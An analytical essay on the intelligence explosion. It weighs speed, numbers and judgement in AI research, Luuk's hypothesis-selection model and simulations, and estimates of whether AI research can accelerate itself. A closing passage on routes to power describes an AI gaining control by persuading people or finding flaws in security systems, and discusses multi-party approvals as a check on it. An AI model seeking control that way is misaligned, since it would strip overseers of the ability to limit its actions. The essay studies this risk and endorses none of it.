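
### Faster, more numerous or better

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three ways he thinks a mind could greatly surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is especially good at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, and need not be any faster.

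Speed and numbers multiply whatever abilities a mind already has. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up promising ideas after one weak experiment, and a thousand copies would probably do the same. Speed and numbers can make up for poor judgement only when trials are quick and easy to run. When Chen and colleagues let agents try a new method every half hour, it made little difference whether they started from a human idea or their own.

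In principle, greater speed could cause an explosion without better minds. Suppose designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months. At that rate, all the doublings together would fit within four years. Chalmers notes that physics would stop this process at some point. It would also require each doubling to be no harder than the last, and chip production to speed up in proportion to the designers, although a chip factory takes years to build however quickly its designer thinks.

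Quality of intelligence differs from speed, because having time to carry out the steps of a program does not enable a person to think of them. One might object that a person with enough paper and patience could carry out any computer program by hand, including one much more intelligent than she is. But she would need someone to give her the program, and she could follow it for a lifetime without understanding its results.

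### When people remain the bottleneck

Suppose that human judgement takes up 20 per cent of the time in AI research, and that nobody can speed it up. Machines do the other 80 per cent *s* times as fast as people did. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1/(0.2 + 0.8/*s*)

If people's share of the research still takes a fifth of the original total time, research can never go more than five times as fast, even if machines finish their part instantly. It speeds up about 3.6 times if the machines work 10 times as fast, and about 4.8 times if they work 100 times as fast.

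The figure of 20 per cent is only an illustration. If judgement took 5 per cent of the time, the limit would be twentyfold. The calculation also assumes that the same number of people must make as many decisions as before. A company could raise the limit by hiring more researchers, or by having machines discard the weakest ideas before people judge them.

If machines also take over judgement, and are as quick at it as at everything else, the limit disappears. Machines that work 10 times as fast as people then make research go 10 times as fast. They might judge worse than people, but that might not matter much, because they complete 10 projects in the time a partnership with human judges completes 3.6. They produce more successful projects if theirs succeed more than 36 per cent as often as the partnership's. At 100 times the speed, their projects need to succeed only about 5 per cent as often.

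So the faster the rest of the work becomes, the more reason a company has to hand judgement over to machines, even if their judgement is poor. This changes if each project also uses scarce computing. If machines succeeded only 5 per cent as often as humans, they would use about 20 times as much computing for each success, and a company might run out of processors before it gained anything.

Some evidence suggests that machines are getting better at such choices. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the people 50 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and making one good decision is easier than guiding a project for six days, which the agents running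 on Claude Opus 4.8 failed to do.

### Choosing what to test

A better judge also saves time by avoiding useless experiments. In the November preprint *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) tries to calculate how much. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, defines intelligence as success in choosing hypotheses when knowledge is held fixed. Two systems have the same information and computing, and each proposes a ranked list of hypotheses for experimenters to test. The more intelligent system has the higher average score over many tasks, with successes near the top of the list counting for more.

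Suppose the three places on a list are worth 3, 2 and 1 points. A system whose first and third hypotheses pass scores 4 out of 6, while one whose second and third pass scores 3 out of 6. The first system did better without any extra facts. A supporter of the knowledge view could still say that it organised the same facts better, so the definition does not settle whether intelligence needs a capacity beyond knowledge.

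Luuk thinks that intelligence can achieve little without enough knowledge. Archimedes found the volume of a sphere and came close to integral calculus, but Luuk argues that he did not discover relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, detailed observations of the planets, calculus, and the experiment that failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. It would be odd to conclude instead that he was less intelligent than later physicists. Luuk argues that a superintelligent machine would be in the same position, because it would start with the knowledge of its time and then have to wait for experiments.

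The example shows convincingly that a brilliant mind can lack what it needs for a discovery. But of the four things Archimedes lacked, only the observations and the ether experiment required instruments. Notation and calculus were products of thought, and a much faster or better mind might have supplied them itself. The argument also includes no estimate of how much a machine could discover from what people already know, including the results of many experiments that nobody has fully put together. Swanson formed his hypothesis about fish oil without any new experiment, and needed one only to test it.

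Luuk answers that a prediction becomes knowledge only when an experiment confirms it, though he accepts that mathematics is an exception. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but didn't detect it until 2012. But a machine might act on a well-supported prediction before anyone had confirmed it, as engineers do when they build something new.

### The speed-up formula

Luuk gives each agent a selection skill, β, between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, and otherwise picks one at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

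β + (1 − β)*r*

Suppose one agent has a skill of 0.9, another has a skill of 0.1, and a tenth of the hypotheses are productive. The first agent's chance of picking a productive hypothesis is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and the second's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The first therefore finds productive hypotheses about 4.8 times as fast (0.91/0.19).

| Share of hypotheses that are productive | Advantage of skill 0.9 over skill 0.1 |
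|---|---|
| All | 1.0 times |
| Half | 1.7 times |
| One in 10 | 4.8 times |
| One in 100 | 8.3 times |
| Almost none | Nearly 9 times |

Good judgement gives no advantage when every choice is good. The advantage grows as good choices become rarer, but it never exceeds 0.9/0.1, or a factor of nine. Luuk concludes that the speed-up from intelligence has an upper limit, however hard the task.

The ceiling of nine depends on giving the weaker agent a skill of 0.1, and nobody has measured this skill in human scientists. If it were 0.001, the ceiling would be 900. The formula also assumes an agent is equally skilled at every task. People can often pick the best of ten options but are much less likely to pick the best of a million. If human skill falls as the task gets harder and the machine's does not, the machine's advantage will grow without the fixed limit Luuk describes.

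### What the simulations show

Luuk also ran simulations in which agents tested hypotheses until they had made every gain they could. Each simulated world contained 100 real hypotheses, some of which an agent could test only after confirming others. In the harder worlds, the agent began with 10 of these confirmed and had to search for the rest among useless hypotheses, which outnumbered the real ones nine to one. A test took one unit of time in digital work and 100 in physical work. In some worlds, 10 of the most important tests also needed permission, which made them slower. The table gives average times over 100 runs.

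| World | Skill 0.1 | Skill 0.9 | Perfect skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 already confirmed, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| 70 already confirmed, three useless per real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Digital, with permissions | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |
| Physical, with permissions | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 |

The perfect selector needed 902 units of time for physical work and 9.4 for digital work. Luuk concludes from this that experiments set a minimum time that no intelligence can reduce. But he had assumed that each physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one, and the ratio of about 96 mostly follows from that assumption.

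The first two rows are more informative. Useless hypotheses made the weaker agent more than four times slower but hardly affected the better one. Luuk thinks this creates a dilemma for anyone who predicts a very fast explosion, because intelligence gives a large advantage only when most hypotheses are useless, and in physical science, searching through them requires slow experiments. He accepts that digital work can combine a large advantage with quick progress.

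He also argues that permissions hold back the most intelligent agents most, because those agents otherwise waste so little time. This is true of the proportional slowdown. In digital work, permissions made the agent with a skill of 0.9 almost five times slower and the agent with a skill of 0.1 only 1.6 times slower. But they added less time to the more skilled agent's work, about 41 units compared with 56.

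Two limits of the model matter more for Good's argument. One is that every agent is given a list of hypotheses, so the model covers judgement but leaves out imagination. No agent can think of a hypothesis that isn't on the list, which Lobachevsky's contemporaries might say he did. All the agents in a world end up with about the same discoveries and differ only in how long they take, so in Bostrom's terms, a better mind can be quicker but can't do what others can't.

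The model also assumes that no agent can invent a more efficient test, which Luuk acknowledges is its strongest assumption. In the physical world, the perfect selector needed about nine tests at 100 units each. Suppose it first used 100 units to develop an instrument that reduced each later test to 10 units. The nine tests would then take 90 units, bringing the total down from about 900 to 190. Luuk replies that a new instrument also needs testing, which takes time. This is right, but researchers do that testing once and may benefit for decades. Real experiments can also settle several hypotheses at once.

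His argument is strongest for something like a new drug, which doctors have to try on patients. He concedes that it is weakest for writing and running programs, which is much of AI research. But training a large model can take months, so some experiments in software research are slow too.

### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI systems already improve AI research enough to keep it accelerating. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no increase in the number of researchers or the amount of computing. They point out that Good's conclusion does not follow just because machines can do all the research, since the research can still slow down if each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

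Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

- The return to research is how fast algorithms become more efficient, compared with how fast research effort grows. An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computing to train an equally capable model. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so this quantity is about 1.
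- The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.
- The effect of capability on research is how much more research gets done when models gain one point on that index. Hardly any direct evidence exists for this.

The product exceeds 1 if the last quantity is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by that much.

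To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit then. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4<sup>1/16</sup>, or about 1.09, per point. This 9 per cent gain is less than the 15 per cent required. At 15 per cent per point, the engineers would be more than nine times as productive.

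Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because the engineers were estimating their own productivity. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. But an average over 16 points can understate recent gains. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

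The best available estimate is that AI research does not yet sustain its own acceleration, but that estimate is rough and could soon be out of date.

Better models may also stop helping if research runs short of something else, such as computing power or human judgement, which Cunningham and colleagues call "taste". They give an extreme example in which capability equals *T* times whichever is smaller, *A* or *T*, where *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power available for training. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further has no effect. In that case, even a very imaginative machine would soon need more computers to make further progress. Better models could help pay for them by bringing in more revenue, but factories and power stations take time to build.

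The acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that people need in the rest of the economy. Machines may become extremely good at work that a program can check quickly, such as making code run faster, without becoming much better at messier work. Only progress on the first kind of work feeds back into AI research. Such an explosion might require little imagination or judgement, because a system that can test thousands of changes a day can find good ones by trial and error.

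It might not go very far, however. Suppose that training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and machines can improve only the one that is easier to test. Even if they reduce its computing to nothing, the other process still uses half of the original total, so efficiency at most doubles. To go further, they would have to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues add that a narrow system might happen to discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which could then improve its broader abilities too.

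### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI systems are likely to have "strange intelligence", meaning abilities far above ours in some respects and far below ours in others. Such a system might transform AI research but be unable to plan a sensible dinner party, which would make it hard to place on a scale from stupid to clever. Even within one subject, it may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make.

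Their definition of general intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they argue that any attempt to reduce it to a single number would be arbitrary. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally reasonable formula that weights tasks differently might give a very different score. People would also do badly on many possible tests, such as detecting electric fields in water or working out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

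This is a problem for some versions of the intelligence explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* interprets the best-known version as a claim about accelerating growth in machines' general intelligence. If general intelligence isn't a single quantity, its growth can't accelerate. But Chalmers's second version needs only one capacity that amplifies itself, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

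Good's definition also doesn't depend on how one weights different intellectual activities, because a machine far better than every person at all of them surpasses people under any weighting. The definition is therefore clear, but very demanding. A machine that designed better computers and proved deeper theorems than anyone would not meet it if people were still better at judging which of two novels was worth publishing.

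A machine that judges novels poorly could still start an intelligence explosion, because designing machines doesn't require that skill. Chalmers notes that even a system well below human level overall could begin the process if it could improve itself. For an explosion, a weakness matters only if it affects machine design and neither people nor other machines can make up for it. Poor judgement about experiments could be such a weakness.

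Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against drawing conclusions from single results. A system can make an absurd mistake and still have outstanding general intelligence, or score high on an IQ test without having broad abilities. By the same reasoning, an AI system's win in the Metaculus Cup does not show that it could run a laboratory, and the two rejected papers do not rule out such systems eventually transforming research.

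A machine could also be dangerous without meeting Good's definition. Luuk expresses an agent's power to affect the world as

*IKC* + *KC* + *C*

where *I* is its intelligence, *K* is its knowledge and *C* is its control, meaning the actions it is able and permitted to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. An agent with *I* = 0.5, *K* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.2 scores 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.35. Doubling its intelligence raises the score to 0.40, while doubling its control raises it to 0.70.

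Luuk offers the formula to distinguish the routes to power, not as a measured law. He built the importance of control into it, so it is not evidence that control matters most. His historical example is better evidence. Leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state have done enormous harm while understanding little about economics or public health. Intelligence might be a way to gain control, for example by persuading people to grant it or by finding flaws in a security system. Luuk replies that persuading one person should not be enough if important actions need approval from several people through separate channels. Whether this safeguard works depends on how well an institution designs its approvals and whether busy staff follow them.

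Some dangers would come from a lack of judgement. If a bank let an AI system make payments without approval, one mistake that no clerk would make could empty thousands of accounts before anyone noticed.
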